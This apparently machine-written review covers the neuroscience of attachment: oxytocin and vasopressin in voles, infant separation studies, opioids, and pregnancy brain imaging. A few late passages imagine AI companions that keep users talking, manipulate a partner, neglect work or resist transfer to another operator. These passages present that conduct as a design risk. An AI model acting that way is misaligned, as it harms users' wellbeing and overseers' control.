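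Comparisons between species helped draw attention to oxytocin. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward areas such as the nucleus accumbens than polygamous montane voles do, according to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*. In *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, Nuccio, Grippo and Singh (2026) describe the classic experiment that followed. Researchers infused oxytocin into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of females without ovaries, and the females came to prefer a partner male over a stranger. An oxytocin blocker infused at the same time prevented this.

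In males, early work pointed instead to vasopressin, a hormone that differs from oxytocin in only two of its nine amino acids. Blocking one of its receptors, V1a, before mating could prevent both the partner preference and the aggression towards strangers. When researchers reduced V1a only in the ventral pallidum, a part of the reward system, males formed weaker preferences but cared for other voles' pups as before, so pair bonding and pup care evidently depend on different mechanisms. Later work showed that either hormone can promote bonding in either sex, although males need less vasopressin than oxytocin.

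Johnson and colleagues used a newer drug, LIT-001, which enters the brain easily and activates the oxytocin receptor with little effect on others. Males that received it before living with a female for four hours formed a preference for her more readily. When they received it after the four hours, just before the test, nine treated males showed no significant preference, while eight control males huddled more with their partners. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an active oxytocin receptor signals to the brain that a companion is present, so a treated male would have less reason to seek out the female who normally provides that signal. This explanation needs more evidence, because the groups were small and treated males still showed a slight preference in the first half of the test. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that more oxytocin means more attachment.

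### Voles without the receptor

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used CRISPR gene editing to create three separate lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. A radioactive molecule that binds to the receptor did not bind in these voles' brains. The team housed each vole with a normal animal of the opposite sex for seven days, then ran the partner preference test in two designs of box.

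Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. They were also more aggressive to strangers than to their partners, though the difference was not significant in males of one line. The preference for partners appeared across three mutations and several laboratories, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one mutation or one experimenter's method.

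The voles could also raise young. In four 20-minute observations during the pups' first days, parents without the receptor spent as much time in contact with their pups as normal parents did. But the pups of mutant mothers weighed less at weaning, and in one line significantly fewer litters survived. Poor milk release is a likely cause, since the mothers' nipples were less swollen. The team excluded six mothers from the observations because of a death in the pair, and all six lacked the receptor. The observations may therefore slightly overstate how well mutant mothers cope.

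Mice without the oxytocin receptor fare much worse than voles without it. The mice cannot release milk, and all their pups die soon after birth. Berendzen and colleagues note that the mice were inbred and the voles were not, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why the two methods disagree

Brains that develop without the receptor may compensate for its absence. The drug studies treated adults that had grown up with normal oxytocin signalling, whereas the mutants never had any through this receptor. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) gives an example of compensation in zebrafish. Reducing the activity of one blood-vessel gene causes severe defects, but fish that lack the gene look normal because other genes become more active.

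Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, which would be the most obvious form of compensation, and no visible change in V1a receptors in the few animals they checked. The brain could still have compensated in many other ways. Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist who studies vole bonds and did not work on the mutants, says in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that when a gene is missing from every cell from birth, nobody knows how far the brain has adjusted.

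A related possibility is redundancy, in which two systems support bonding all along and either is enough, so the animal doesn't have to adjust to the loss of one. Oxytocin can bind to vasopressin receptors, and it might act through those when its own are missing. Berendzen and Manoli cite an experiment in which male prairie voles cared less for pups only when researchers blocked both hormones.

The drug results may also have been misleading. If the older blockers acted on vasopressin receptors as well, they could have prevented bonding by blocking two systems at once. This cannot be the whole explanation, because bonding was also disrupted when researchers used viruses to reduce the oxytocin receptor itself in the nucleus accumbens of otherwise normal voles. The effect of LIT-001 before cohabitation likewise suggests that the receptor can promote a bond when present.

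Different experiments would separate these explanations:

- **Compensation:** remove the receptor only in adulthood. If bonding then fails, the lifelong mutants must have adapted. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a tool that changes the activity of genes in adult voles without cutting their DNA.
- **Redundancy:** breed voles without V1a, and others without either receptor. Redundancy predicts that the double mutants will have much more trouble bonding than either single mutant.
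- **Unspecific drugs:** give the old blockers to voles that have no oxytocin receptor. Any effect on bonding must come from somewhere else.

More recent work suggests that the two methods disagree partly because a test after a week of living together is too late to detect oxytocin's effects. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, followed one of the mutant lines from the first meeting while recording activity in the nucleus accumbens. The deletion made females less sociable towards an unfamiliar male and males more sociable towards an unfamiliar female.

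After five days with a female, all ten normal males preferred their partners. Of nine mutant males without the receptor, five preferred the partner and three strongly preferred the stranger. Those three had spent more of the first meeting pressed against their partners, while the others had spent more of it sniffing theirs. Perhaps a male without the receptor has to learn who his partner is by investigating her, but the correlations come from only six or seven animals.

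Long and colleagues propose that oxytocin speeds up bonding but is not strictly necessary for it, which would reconcile the drug and gene results. An earlier study from the same laboratory supports this, since mutants took about twice as long as normal voles to bond with a mate. The new data on females fit less well. Ten mutant females preferred their partners after six hours, the earliest point at which normal females reliably do. Their preference was as strong as that of normal females, but they avoided the stranger more.

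### Friends and strangers

Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex, and the receptor seems to matter more for these peer bonds. Annaliese Beery, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies them. Beery, Lopez and colleagues found in *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles* (2021) that normal females work harder to reach a familiar animal than an unfamiliar one, whether male or female. Her group then tested voles from the mutant line in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025).

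Sanders, who described the study for the university, reports that normal voles preferred a companion after about 24 hours together. The mutants showed no preference by then and took up to a week to form one. The group also put established companions into connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companion at first and mingled later, whereas the mutants mixed at once. In another test, females could press a lever to reach another vole. Normal females pressed more for a companion than for a stranger. Mutant females did not, although they still pressed more for a mate than for a strange male.

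Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom a vole is social with more than how social it is. The mutants were also less aggressive towards strangers and avoided them less, so normal oxytocin signalling seems to help a vole reject outsiders as well as stay close to its friends. This reduced avoidance differs from the behaviour of the females in Long and colleagues' study, which kept away from strange males. The sex of the stranger and the kind of bond may both contribute to the difference.

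The study also provides the best evidence so far against one form of compensation. When the group electrically stimulated slices of the mutants' nucleus accumbens, the tissue released less oxytocin than normal, and from fewer sites. But as The Transmitter notes, the remaining oxytocin could still act through vasopressin receptors, and nobody has measured its release in these animals during a social encounter.

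### Starting to care for young

In parental care, too, oxytocin matters most at the beginning. Jamieson and Kohl review experiments on rats and sheep in which oxytocin delivered to the brain helped females start caring for young, while oxytocin blockers delayed them. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slow to start caring for pups, but their care is then close to normal. Birth itself appears to help trigger care. Females that deliver by Caesarean section retrieve pups later and groom them less, and a dose of oxytocin partly corrects this.

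Deleting the receptor for prolactin, the milk hormone, from the MPOA of mice abolishes maternal care but leaves milk production intact. Gene deletion can therefore reveal a hormone signal that maternal care requires, but the established care of pups does not seem to require oxytocin.

*Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, 2015) showed how a signal that starts care might work. The team housed virgin female mice with a mother and her litter, and gave some of them oxytocin or used light to make their oxytocin neurons release it. These females began to retrieve pups sooner. Oxytocin delivered directly to the left auditory cortex was enough to speed up the learning, and that side also had more oxytocin receptors than the right.

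Recordings from individual neurons suggested why. In an experienced mother, a pup call produces excitation in the left auditory cortex, followed by closely matched inhibition, so her neurons fire with precise, reliable timing. In a virgin, the two are poorly matched and the response is weak. When the team paired pup calls with oxytocin, inhibition first dropped, which let the calls excite the cells more strongly. Over the following hours, inhibition recovered and came to match the new excitation pattern. The virgin's neurons then responded to the calls much as a mother's do, and continued to do so after the oxytocin was gone.

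Pup calls also reach the oxytocin neurons, through a relay in the thalamus. A call can therefore trigger the release of oxytocin, which makes the cortex more responsive to later calls. This loop makes calls easier to detect and learn about, but it doesn't make them pleasant or make retrieval worthwhile. The female's motive to act on a call has to come from elsewhere, such as the MPOA and the dopamine system.

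In mice, oxytocin also acts on the ventral tegmental area to increase dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, and this signalling correlates with how much individual mothers groom their pups. Oxytocin can therefore make contact with the young more rewarding, but it is not itself the reward.

### Nasal sprays in people

Human studies usually deliver oxytocin as a nasal spray. Little of the hormone enters the brain, and it can also act on vasopressin receptors, so even a clear effect would be hard to attribute to the oxytocin receptor.

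*Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005) made oxytocin spray famous. Male students played a game in which an investor started with 12 units of money and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken a placebo. On average, the oxytocin group sent 17% more.

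Oxytocin had no effect when a random process, rather than a person, decided the investor's return, so it had not simply made the men more willing to take risks. It also did not make the strangers return more money, which means that the study that did most for oxytocin's reputation found an effect on trust but not on generosity.

The original trust effect was significant by only a modest margin, on a one-sided test. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 677 men and an analysis plan fixed beforehand. Ernst Fehr worked on both studies. The replication had a better than 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but found none under the original conditions. A later search through the data suggested that oxytocin might increase trust in men who were not very trusting to begin with, and only when they had no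 contact with the other players, but results found this way often disappear when retested.

Doctors hoped that oxytocin would help autistic children with social difficulties, and some small trials were encouraging. Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*. They randomly assigned 290 participants aged 3 to 17 to daily oxytocin or a placebo for 24 weeks. Carers rated social withdrawal on a scale from 0 to 39, where lower is better. Scores fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and by 3.5 with the placebo. The 0.2-point difference was far from significant, and the confidence interval ruled out a benefit of more than about 1.5 points. Because scores also improved with the placebo, a trial without a placebo group could easily have credited the improvement to oxytocin.

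Other experiments tested whether oxytocin makes people kinder to everyone or only to their own group. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (2010), De Dreu, Greer and colleagues divided men into small groups and gave each man money. He could keep it, spend it to benefit his group, or spend it to benefit his group and harm a rival group. Men who had taken oxytocin spent more on their own group but no more on harming the rival group. In another experiment, oxytocin made men less cooperative towards a rival group when that group could seriously harm their own.

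De Dreu and colleagues followed this with *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), in which Dutch men considered whether to sacrifice one person to save several. After oxytocin, they were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German one. De Dreu's team concluded that oxytocin promotes favouritism and, to a lesser extent, a low opinion of outsiders. Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs replied in print that the data supported only the claim about favouritism, and that goodwill towards one's own group need not come at the expense of others.

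In *Oxytocin-enforced norm compliance reduces xenophobic outgroup rejection*, Marsh, Scheele and colleagues (2017) found a more favourable pattern when they asked 183 people to divide donations between needy locals and refugees. Among participants with little hostility to foreigners, oxytocin increased donations to refugees. Among more hostile participants, it did so only when they also learned that their peers had given generously. These studies were much smaller than the trust replication and deserve the same caution until someone repeats them on that scale. If they hold up, oxytocin strengthens whatever social leaning a person already has or the situation already encourages.

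### What kind of signal oxytocin is

Oxytocin is best described as a neuromodulator, a substance that adjusts how circuits respond rather than carrying one particular message. In the worm *C. elegans*, males without a related substance still try to mate, but they perform the steps in a disjointed way. Berendzen and Manoli compare the roles of the two substances and suggest that, in mammals, oxytocin may affect how soon a social behaviour begins, how likely and intense it is, and how long it lasts.

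Reinforcement learning has a natural place for such a signal. Many learning systems update the value of a cue like this:

new value = old value + α × reward prediction error

The learning rate, α, determines how much one experience counts. If a meeting with a companion brings 10 units more reward than expected, the value the animal assigns to that companion rises by 1 when α is 0.1 and by 3 when α is 0.3. At the higher rate, the animal needs fewer meetings to form a bond, but it also turns against the companion just as quickly if meetings bring less reward than expected. A signal that raised α for social cues, and made those cues easier to notice, would therefore speed up both bonding and rejection. This is a simplification, since oxytocin can also make company more rewarding, but it shows how one substance could support both friendship and hostility without rewarding either.

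An artificial oxytocin of this kind would therefore need an existing motive to help. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the coupling weight makes a partner's hunger matter to an agent. If that weight is zero, an agent that detects hunger sooner has gained information but no reason to help, and it could use the information to manipulate the partner. A designer would have to build the motive first and then add the modulator to direct attention and learning towards those in need.

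Copying the biology closely would also copy its partiality. A vole benefits from telling companions from strangers and driving the strangers off, but a system that serves many people would have to notice a stranger's needs as readily as a long-standing user's. Johnson and colleagues' result suggests a further risk. If an internal signal stands for the presence of a companion, anything that switches the signal on directly may weaken the search for the companion, much as a drug that ended hunger would weaken the search for food.

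A designer who wants to know what keeps an AI's care in place would need to test a component in two ways. Training an agent without the component from the start shows whether it can learn to manage without it, while switching the component off after training shows whether the finished agent relies on it. The results could differ, as they appear to have done in voles, which managed without oxytocin signaling when a gene deletion removed it from the start but not when drugs blocked it later.

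## Separation and deprivation studies of infant attachment

An infant also works to stay near its carer, driven by its own motives and brain circuits. An AI modelled on the infant would therefore have different motives from one modelled on the parent. Researchers have learned most about the infant's side of the bond by separating infants from their carers.

### Closeness as a set goal

John Bowlby, the British psychoanalyst who founded attachment theory, began with children who had been evacuated in wartime or had stayed in hospital without visits from their parents. Petters (2019), in *The Attachment Control System and Computational Modeling*, explains that Bowlby chose to study separation partly because there were records of it, whereas other kinds of family trouble were not reliably documented. The psychoanalysis of the time traced behaviour to inner drives and treated infants as having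 little interest in other people for their own sake, so it could not explain what he saw. Bowlby turned first to the study of animal behaviour, including work on imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. By 1969 he had settled on the control system, an idea from engineering.

A control system compares a measured quantity with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. In Bowlby's account of attachment, the quantity is the infant's distance from the carer. When she is too far away or has been away too long, the infant cries or crawls after her until she is near enough. Fear reduces the distance the infant will tolerate. Suppose a toddler tolerates 5 metres when calm but only half a metre when frightened. While he is calm and his mother is 3 metres away, he goes on playing. If a loud bang frightens him, he is now 2.5 metres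 too far from her, and he runs back although she has not moved.

The same mechanism makes the carer a secure base, because an infant whose limit is satisfied is free to explore. Petters notes that Bowlby did not want to explain the tie by asserting that the infant "wants" or "loves" its mother, which would leave the wanting unexplained. A control system avoids this problem, and Petters argues that programmers can now build one.

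The adult has a matching system. According to *Attachment Theory as a New Paradigm*, maternal behaviour and attachment behaviour have the same function, protecting the child, but different goals. The infant's system is satisfied when the adult is close, whether or not the adult is well.

### The Strange Situation

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, devised the standard test of attachment in human infants. In the Strange Situation, a child of about one year explores an unfamiliar playroom with a parent. A stranger comes in, and the parent leaves and returns twice. Observers pay most attention to the reunions.

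*Attachment Theory* (MacDowell Kaswan, Giuliano and Kaffman, 2026) describes four patterns of attachment. A secure child calms down when the parent returns. An anxious child is very distressed by the separation and hard to soothe afterwards, while an avoidant child shows little distress and may ignore or reject the parent. A disorganised child mixes anxious and avoidant behaviour. The amount of crying is a poor measure of attachment, since an avoidant child may cry very little.

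Care affects which attachment pattern a child shows. MacDowell Kaswan and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Toth's group in which depressed mothers and their toddlers had weekly therapy together. The treated toddlers became more secure than untreated ones, and even more secure than the children of mothers without depression. The improvement was still present about seven years later.

### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

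In the 1950s most psychologists thought that an infant loves its mother because she relieves its hunger. Harlow (1958) tested this in *The Nature of Love* with eight newborn macaque monkeys. Each had access to two artificial mothers, one of bare wire mesh and the other of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both were warm. The cloth mother supplied milk to four of the monkeys and the wire mother to the other four.

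Infant monkeys spent far more time on the cloth mother than on the wire one throughout 165 days of testing, whichever mother fed them. Those fed by the wire mother became less responsive to her as they grew. If affection came from food, they should have become more attached to her. Four other monkeys had met artificial mothers only in brief test sessions, where they showed no affection for them. When these monkeys were 250 days old and already eating solid food, Harlow attached both mothers to their cages. The monkeys screamed and kept away for the first day or two, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one, although neither had ever fed them.

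The cloth mother also worked as a secure base. Harlow put four of the original eight monkeys in a strange room, about two metres across, for three minutes at a time. With the cloth mother there, they clutched her at first, then made trips to examine objects and came back to her. Without her, many crouched, rocked or ran about screaming. Her presence halved their distress scores. The later *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes frightening the infants with a mechanical bear that beat a drum. They ran to the cloth mother regardless of which mother had fed them.

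Harlow then removed the mothers from the first four monkeys' cages and, over the next six months, tested how the monkeys behaved at reunions. They now clung to the cloth mother, rarely left her and ignored the objects they used to explore. But when Harlow covered her with a clear plastic box, they soon began to explore again, using the box as their base. Seeing her was enough to reassure them, at least for a few minutes.

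Harlow judged that the infants loved the cloth mother as much as infants love a real one, but he had watched only two infants with real mothers. The cloth mother could satisfy an infant's wish for closeness without giving it the upbringing it needed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* reports that infants raised without mothers became reclusive, and that some of those raised in complete isolation injured themselves or refused to eat and died.

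### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Evidence from human children is usually hard to interpret because those who grow up in institutions differ from others in many ways. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project addressed this by assigning children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a trained foster family. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the institutions had twelve children per carer.

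*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports 68 children in each randomised group. Children in the comparison group could leave their institution if a place in a family came up later, and some did. Comparing the groups as first assigned therefore probably understates the benefit of foster care.

Even so, the foster children were more often securely attached at 42 months, and less irritable as adolescents. *Early stress exposure* reports that they recovered significantly more of their cognitive ability, and that leaving the institution early may have mattered. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that withdrawn, inhibited behaviour decreased once a child's care improved, while indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers decreased more slowly.

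*Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites a 60% rate of disorganised attachment among institutionalised children outside this trial, against 15–24% in comparison groups. Because the Bucharest trial was randomised, it shows that the move to a family caused the improvements. But a foster family also provides conversation, play and individual attention, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the attachment itself.

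### Separation calls and opioids

Young mammals call when they are alone. *On the nature of grief* reports that these calls have a similar structure across mammals, birds and crocodilians, and that they raise stress hormones in carers.

Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who did most to trace the brain system behind these calls, thought that losing a companion resembled opioid withdrawal. In the 1970s his group found that low doses of morphine quietened separated puppies. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* reports that in isolated infant guinea pigs, a low dose of morphine cut calls to about 6% of baseline, while naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, raised them by 52%. Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce the calls, and *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* lists three effective sites: the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsomedial thalamus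 and the periaqueductal grey. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, also organises a mother's movements as she cares for pups.

Mice without the mu-opioid receptor, morphine's main target, help to rule out the possibility that morphine quietens animals just by sedating them. Scientific American's *Researchers Find Brain Receptors Linked to Mother-Infant Bonding* reports that pups without the receptor called less than normal pups when separated from their mothers, and that morphine did not affect them. Two thirds of the pups without the receptor settled in a strange mother's nest, whereas all the normal pups chose familiar surroundings. According to *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation*, pups without the receptor showed normal distress at other threats, so they had not lost the ability to be upset.

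Blocking the opioid receptor with naloxone increases pups' calling, but deleting the receptor's gene reduces it. If opioids only soothed separated infants, pups without the receptor should call more. A likely explanation is that opioid signals first make the mother rewarding, so a pup that never found her rewarding has little reason to call when she is gone. As with oxytocin in voles, the effects of a lifelong deletion and a short-acting drug are not directly comparable, because the deletion is present throughout development.

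Garbugino, Centofante and D'Amato (2016), in *Early Social Enrichment Improves Social Motivation and Skills*, also found that the mutant pups called about as much on clean bedding as on bedding from their own nest. When a second nursing female helped to raise them, they called less on their own bedding but no less on clean bedding. The extra care seems to have made them respond to the smell of their own nest, even without the receptor.

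MacDowell Kaswan and colleagues report that AgRP neurons, the hunger cells of the hypothalamus, also become active when a mouse pup loses its mother, and that activating them makes the pup call. The mother's return or warmth quickly reduces their activity, but milk does not. Harlow's monkeys likewise preferred contact to milk.

### The dispute over basic emotions

Panksepp counted the separation system as one of seven inborn emotional systems, which he named in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. PANIC, also called SADNESS, produces distress at separation, and CARE produces nurturing. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes his view that each system has its own circuits below the cortex and generates its own feeling.

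Much of the evidence comes from animals without a cortex. Rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still played, and six of eight females raised their litters. When 16 graduate students watched such a rat play with an intact one and guessed which had no cortex, most picked the wrong animal. Children born without a cerebral cortex smile and cry at appropriate moments. Animals will also work to turn on stimulation of some emotional sites in the brain and to turn off stimulation of others, which Panksepp took as evidence that they feel the stimulation.

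The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his work on how the amygdala learns about threats, accepts that mammals have inborn survival circuits but denies that activity in them amounts to a feeling. In his view, a feeling requires further processing in the cortex. Rats that play or nurse without a cortex are consistent with this view, because he would expect the behaviour to survive. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes that categories such as fear and sadness each correspond to a dedicated circuit. She argues that cases of each emotion vary too much in body and brain for that, and that the brain constructs emotions from bodily sensations, past experience and concepts.

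Davis and Montag concede that nobody can measure feelings directly, even in people, and that the number of distinct basic feelings is unsettled. This makes LeDoux's objection hard to answer. Barrett's is easier to test, and separation calls support Panksepp fairly well, since particular brain sites and a particular receptor affect them. But a circuit that controls a call may be only part of what people mean by sadness.

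An engineer can copy what PANIC does without resolving most of this dispute. The program needs a variable that rises with separation and actions that lower it, and Bowlby described both in his control system without mentioning feeling. The dispute does matter for whether the program would suffer. If Panksepp was right that the unpleasant feeling drives the animal's behavior, copying the function closely might copy the feeling too. On LeDoux's view, a copy of the survival circuit alone would feel nothing.

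### Attachment to a carer who causes pain

Regina Sullivan, a neuroscientist who studies infant rats, has shown that attachment can form despite pain. A newborn rat is blind and deaf and finds its mother largely by her smell, which it has to learn. In Sullivan's experiments, pups smell a new odour while receiving a mild electric shock of 0.5 milliamps. Pups aged nine days or younger learn to approach the odour, as they would their mother's, whereas older rats learn to avoid it. *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* concludes that the infant's system makes it prefer its mother whether she causes pain or pleasure.

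The pup does register the pain. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment produces distinctive infant trauma* explains that the pain signal reaches the amygdala but does not produce the changes there that normally underlie fear learning. Those changes require the stress hormone corticosterone, and very young pups have little of it. The pup learns the odour through other brain areas, including the olfactory bulb.

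From about the tenth day, the same pairing of odour and shock produces avoidance. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that silencing the amygdala during training prevents older pups from learning to avoid the odour. The change comes as pups begin to walk and leave the nest. A pup that can't walk has nowhere else to go, so rejecting a rough mother would kill it. Once it can move around, it gains more from learning what to avoid.

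For a short time after the change, the mother's presence can reverse it. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes an experiment in which pups of this age learned to avoid the odour when alone but to prefer it when their mother was present. Her presence lowered their corticosterone, and restoring the hormone brought the avoidance back.

Poor care still affects pups' attachment behaviour. Rat mothers with too little bedding become erratic and sometimes drag or step on their pups. MacDowell Kaswan and colleagues describe work in which such pups, at 13 days old, approached their anaesthetised mother abnormally and attached less to her nipples. Blocking corticosterone prevented these effects, and giving corticosterone to ordinary pups in the mother's presence caused them.

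The damage was less consistent in mice. Only about half the pups in a litter showed the abnormal approach, and at 18 days they still preferred their mother to a new object. *Erratic Maternal Care Induces Avoidant-Like Attachment Deficits in a Mouse Model* also reports that contact with an "aunt" cut the calls of separated pups by about 70%, whether or not their own mother had been erratic. The quality of care alters how infants behave towards their carer, but they become attached to both good and bad carers.

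### The need for company

Adult mammals also seek company, and recent work suggests that their brains regulate social contact much as they regulate food intake. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her sister once reunited. This effect stopped growing after five days, and an hour together satisfied the need. The strength of the effect varied greatly between six strains of mice.

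The team then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, which lies within the medial preoptic area (MPOA), the hub of parental care. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as she had company. A second group did the reverse. The experiments with light gave the results one would expect of a drive:

| Neurons | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them |
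|---|---|---|
| Active in isolation | Mice that already had company sought more; they avoided the place where the light came on | Less contact at reunion |
| Active at reunion | Isolated mice sought less contact; they preferred the place where the light came on | No increase in contact |

The lack of effect in the last cell is a weakness, because silencing a satiety signal should have prolonged the contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have reached too few of the neurons or that other satiety signals exist. However, most of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company can switch off the need for contact.

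Mice sense that they have company mainly through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider sought as much contact afterwards as mice kept fully alone. In an experiment that recalls Harlow's work with monkeys, researchers gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice sought less contact with their sisters. Trips through a bare tunnel did not have this effect. Brushing against the cloth inhibited over 90% of the isolation neurons. The most socially sensitive strain preferred cloth, but another common strain did not, so touch may matter less in some mice.

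In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, isolation raises a drive, and reunion is rewarding because it lowers that drive. The cloth tunnel shows the usual weakness of such a system: the brain regulates its estimate of how much company the animal has, and a piece of fabric can change that estimate. Care seems to involve different cells even in this small region, since meeting a pup did not engage the isolation and reunion neurons the way meeting a sister did.

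### Wanting someone near and wanting them well

An AI could have a drive for closeness or a drive to meet the other's needs, and the two would reward opposite behavior in some ordinary situations. For example, someone may have talked to an AI companion all evening and would be better off asleep. A reward that depends on closeness falls when they say goodnight, so the AI can learn to keep the person talking, whereas a reward that depends on the person's own need, as in Yoshida and Man's simulations, rises. An engineer who observed only the friendly conversation beforehand could not tell which drive the AI had, so separating the AI from the person is the better test, as separation was for Harlow.

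After long separations, Harlow's monkeys clung instead of exploring. An AI with a similar drive might neglect its work to stay in contact, or resist a transfer to another operator. It might also suffer, if such a drive comes with feelings. Reser, who would give an AI an infant's attachment, could reply that infants who receive reliable care tolerate separation well. That is true of many children, but the AI's good behaviour would then depend on how people treat it.

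Sullivan's rats raise a further difficulty for his proposal. An infant has to attach to whichever carer it has because it cannot survive alone, but an AI has no such need to be loyal to a bad carer. If it bonded early to whoever trained or used it, it would bond as readily with a criminal as with a conscientious developer. A designer would have to give the AI some independent way to judge its carer, which young rats lack.

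Bowlby's control system may still be worth copying if it regulates something other than proximity. A toddler explores freely when things are calm and returns to its mother when something alarms it. Similarly, an AI agent could work alone on routine tasks, with a limit on its independence that tightened as the stakes or its own uncertainty rose, sending it back to its human supervisors. It would need their guidance at those moments and could let them leave once they had given it.

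## Brain imaging and hormone studies of human parents

Research on human parents relies mostly on brain scans and hormone samples, because researchers cannot silence cells in a person's hypothalamus to see whether caregiving stops. These methods can show that parents' brains change over time and that some changes correlate with a stronger bond, but they cannot show which circuit makes a parent care.

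### What a scan can resolve

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures the volume of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's cell bodies. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which indicates where neurons are more active. Both methods divide the brain into small blocks called voxels and give one value for each.

Rigo, Giannotti and colleagues (2025), in *An exploratory fMRI study on the association of parental involvement in childcare*, played infant cries and laughter to mothers and scanned their brains using cubic voxels 3 millimetres wide. Paternina-Die, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *The Paternal Transition Entails Neuroanatomic Adaptations*, studied fathers using narrower voxels but blurred the images with a 12-millimetre filter, a routine step that makes different brains easier to compare.

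The cells that affect parental care in rodents are far too closely mixed for brain imaging to separate. Jamieson and Kohl report that about 80% of the galanin neurons in the MPOA also carry an oestrogen receptor. Another group of MPOA neurons, marked by the calcitonin receptor, also promotes care, but only about a fifth of them make galanin. One voxel would average all of these cells with their neighbours. The amygdala poses the same problem because it contains both cells that promote care and cells that suppress it.

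Paternina-Die and colleagues left deep structures out of their measurements of brain anatomy because automatic estimates of their volume are unreliable. Human studies are therefore most informative about the cortex, while the rodent experiments are most informative about the hypothalamus. Hormone samples are limited in a similar way, because the level in urine or blood does not show how strongly the hormone acts on a particular brain region.

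### Before and after pregnancy

For *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure* (2016), Elseline Hoekzema and her colleagues scanned 25 women before they conceived their first child and again about ten weeks after the birth, along with 20 women who did not become pregnant. The mothers had lost grey matter in much the same places on both sides of the brain, mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes and along the midline. The pattern was so consistent that a computer program could tell from each woman's scans whether she had been pregnant. The affected areas overlapped about three times as much as expected by chance with the network people use to work out what others think and feel.

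Grey matter also shrinks in adolescence, probably in part because the brain prunes connections between neurons, so its loss in mothers may not be damage. A scan cannot distinguish pruning from changes in supporting cells or blood flow. The mothers' scores on memory tests did not fall significantly.

Hoekzema, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity*, repeated the comparison with 40 women who became pregnant and 40 who did not, and found losses in all the same areas. They also collected urine throughout pregnancy and found that the grey-matter change correlated with oestradiol, especially in the last three months, but not with stress, sleep, breastfeeding or type of delivery. When 28 of the mothers returned a year after the birth, much of the loss remained, although the hippocampus and some other areas had partly recovered.

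A larger Spanish cohort followed in 2025. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* lists 127 women in their first pregnancy, 20 female partners of pregnant women, and 32 women without children. According to AlphaGalileo's *94% of the grey matter in the brains of mothers undergoes changes*, grey matter shrank by up to 4.9% during pregnancy and partly recovered over the six months after birth. The 94% is the share of grey matter that changed. Women whose oestrogens rose and fell more also lost and regained more grey matter.

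It is less clear how long the change lasts. *Do Pregnancy-Induced Brain Changes Reverse?* found most of the reductions still present after six years, but only seven of the original 25 mothers came back. *Enduring maternal brain changes and their role in mediating motherhood's impact* studied much older women and found more grey matter in mothers than in non-mothers. But it compared different women at one point in time, so the two groups may have differed before the mothers had children.

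### Does the change make mothers more caring?

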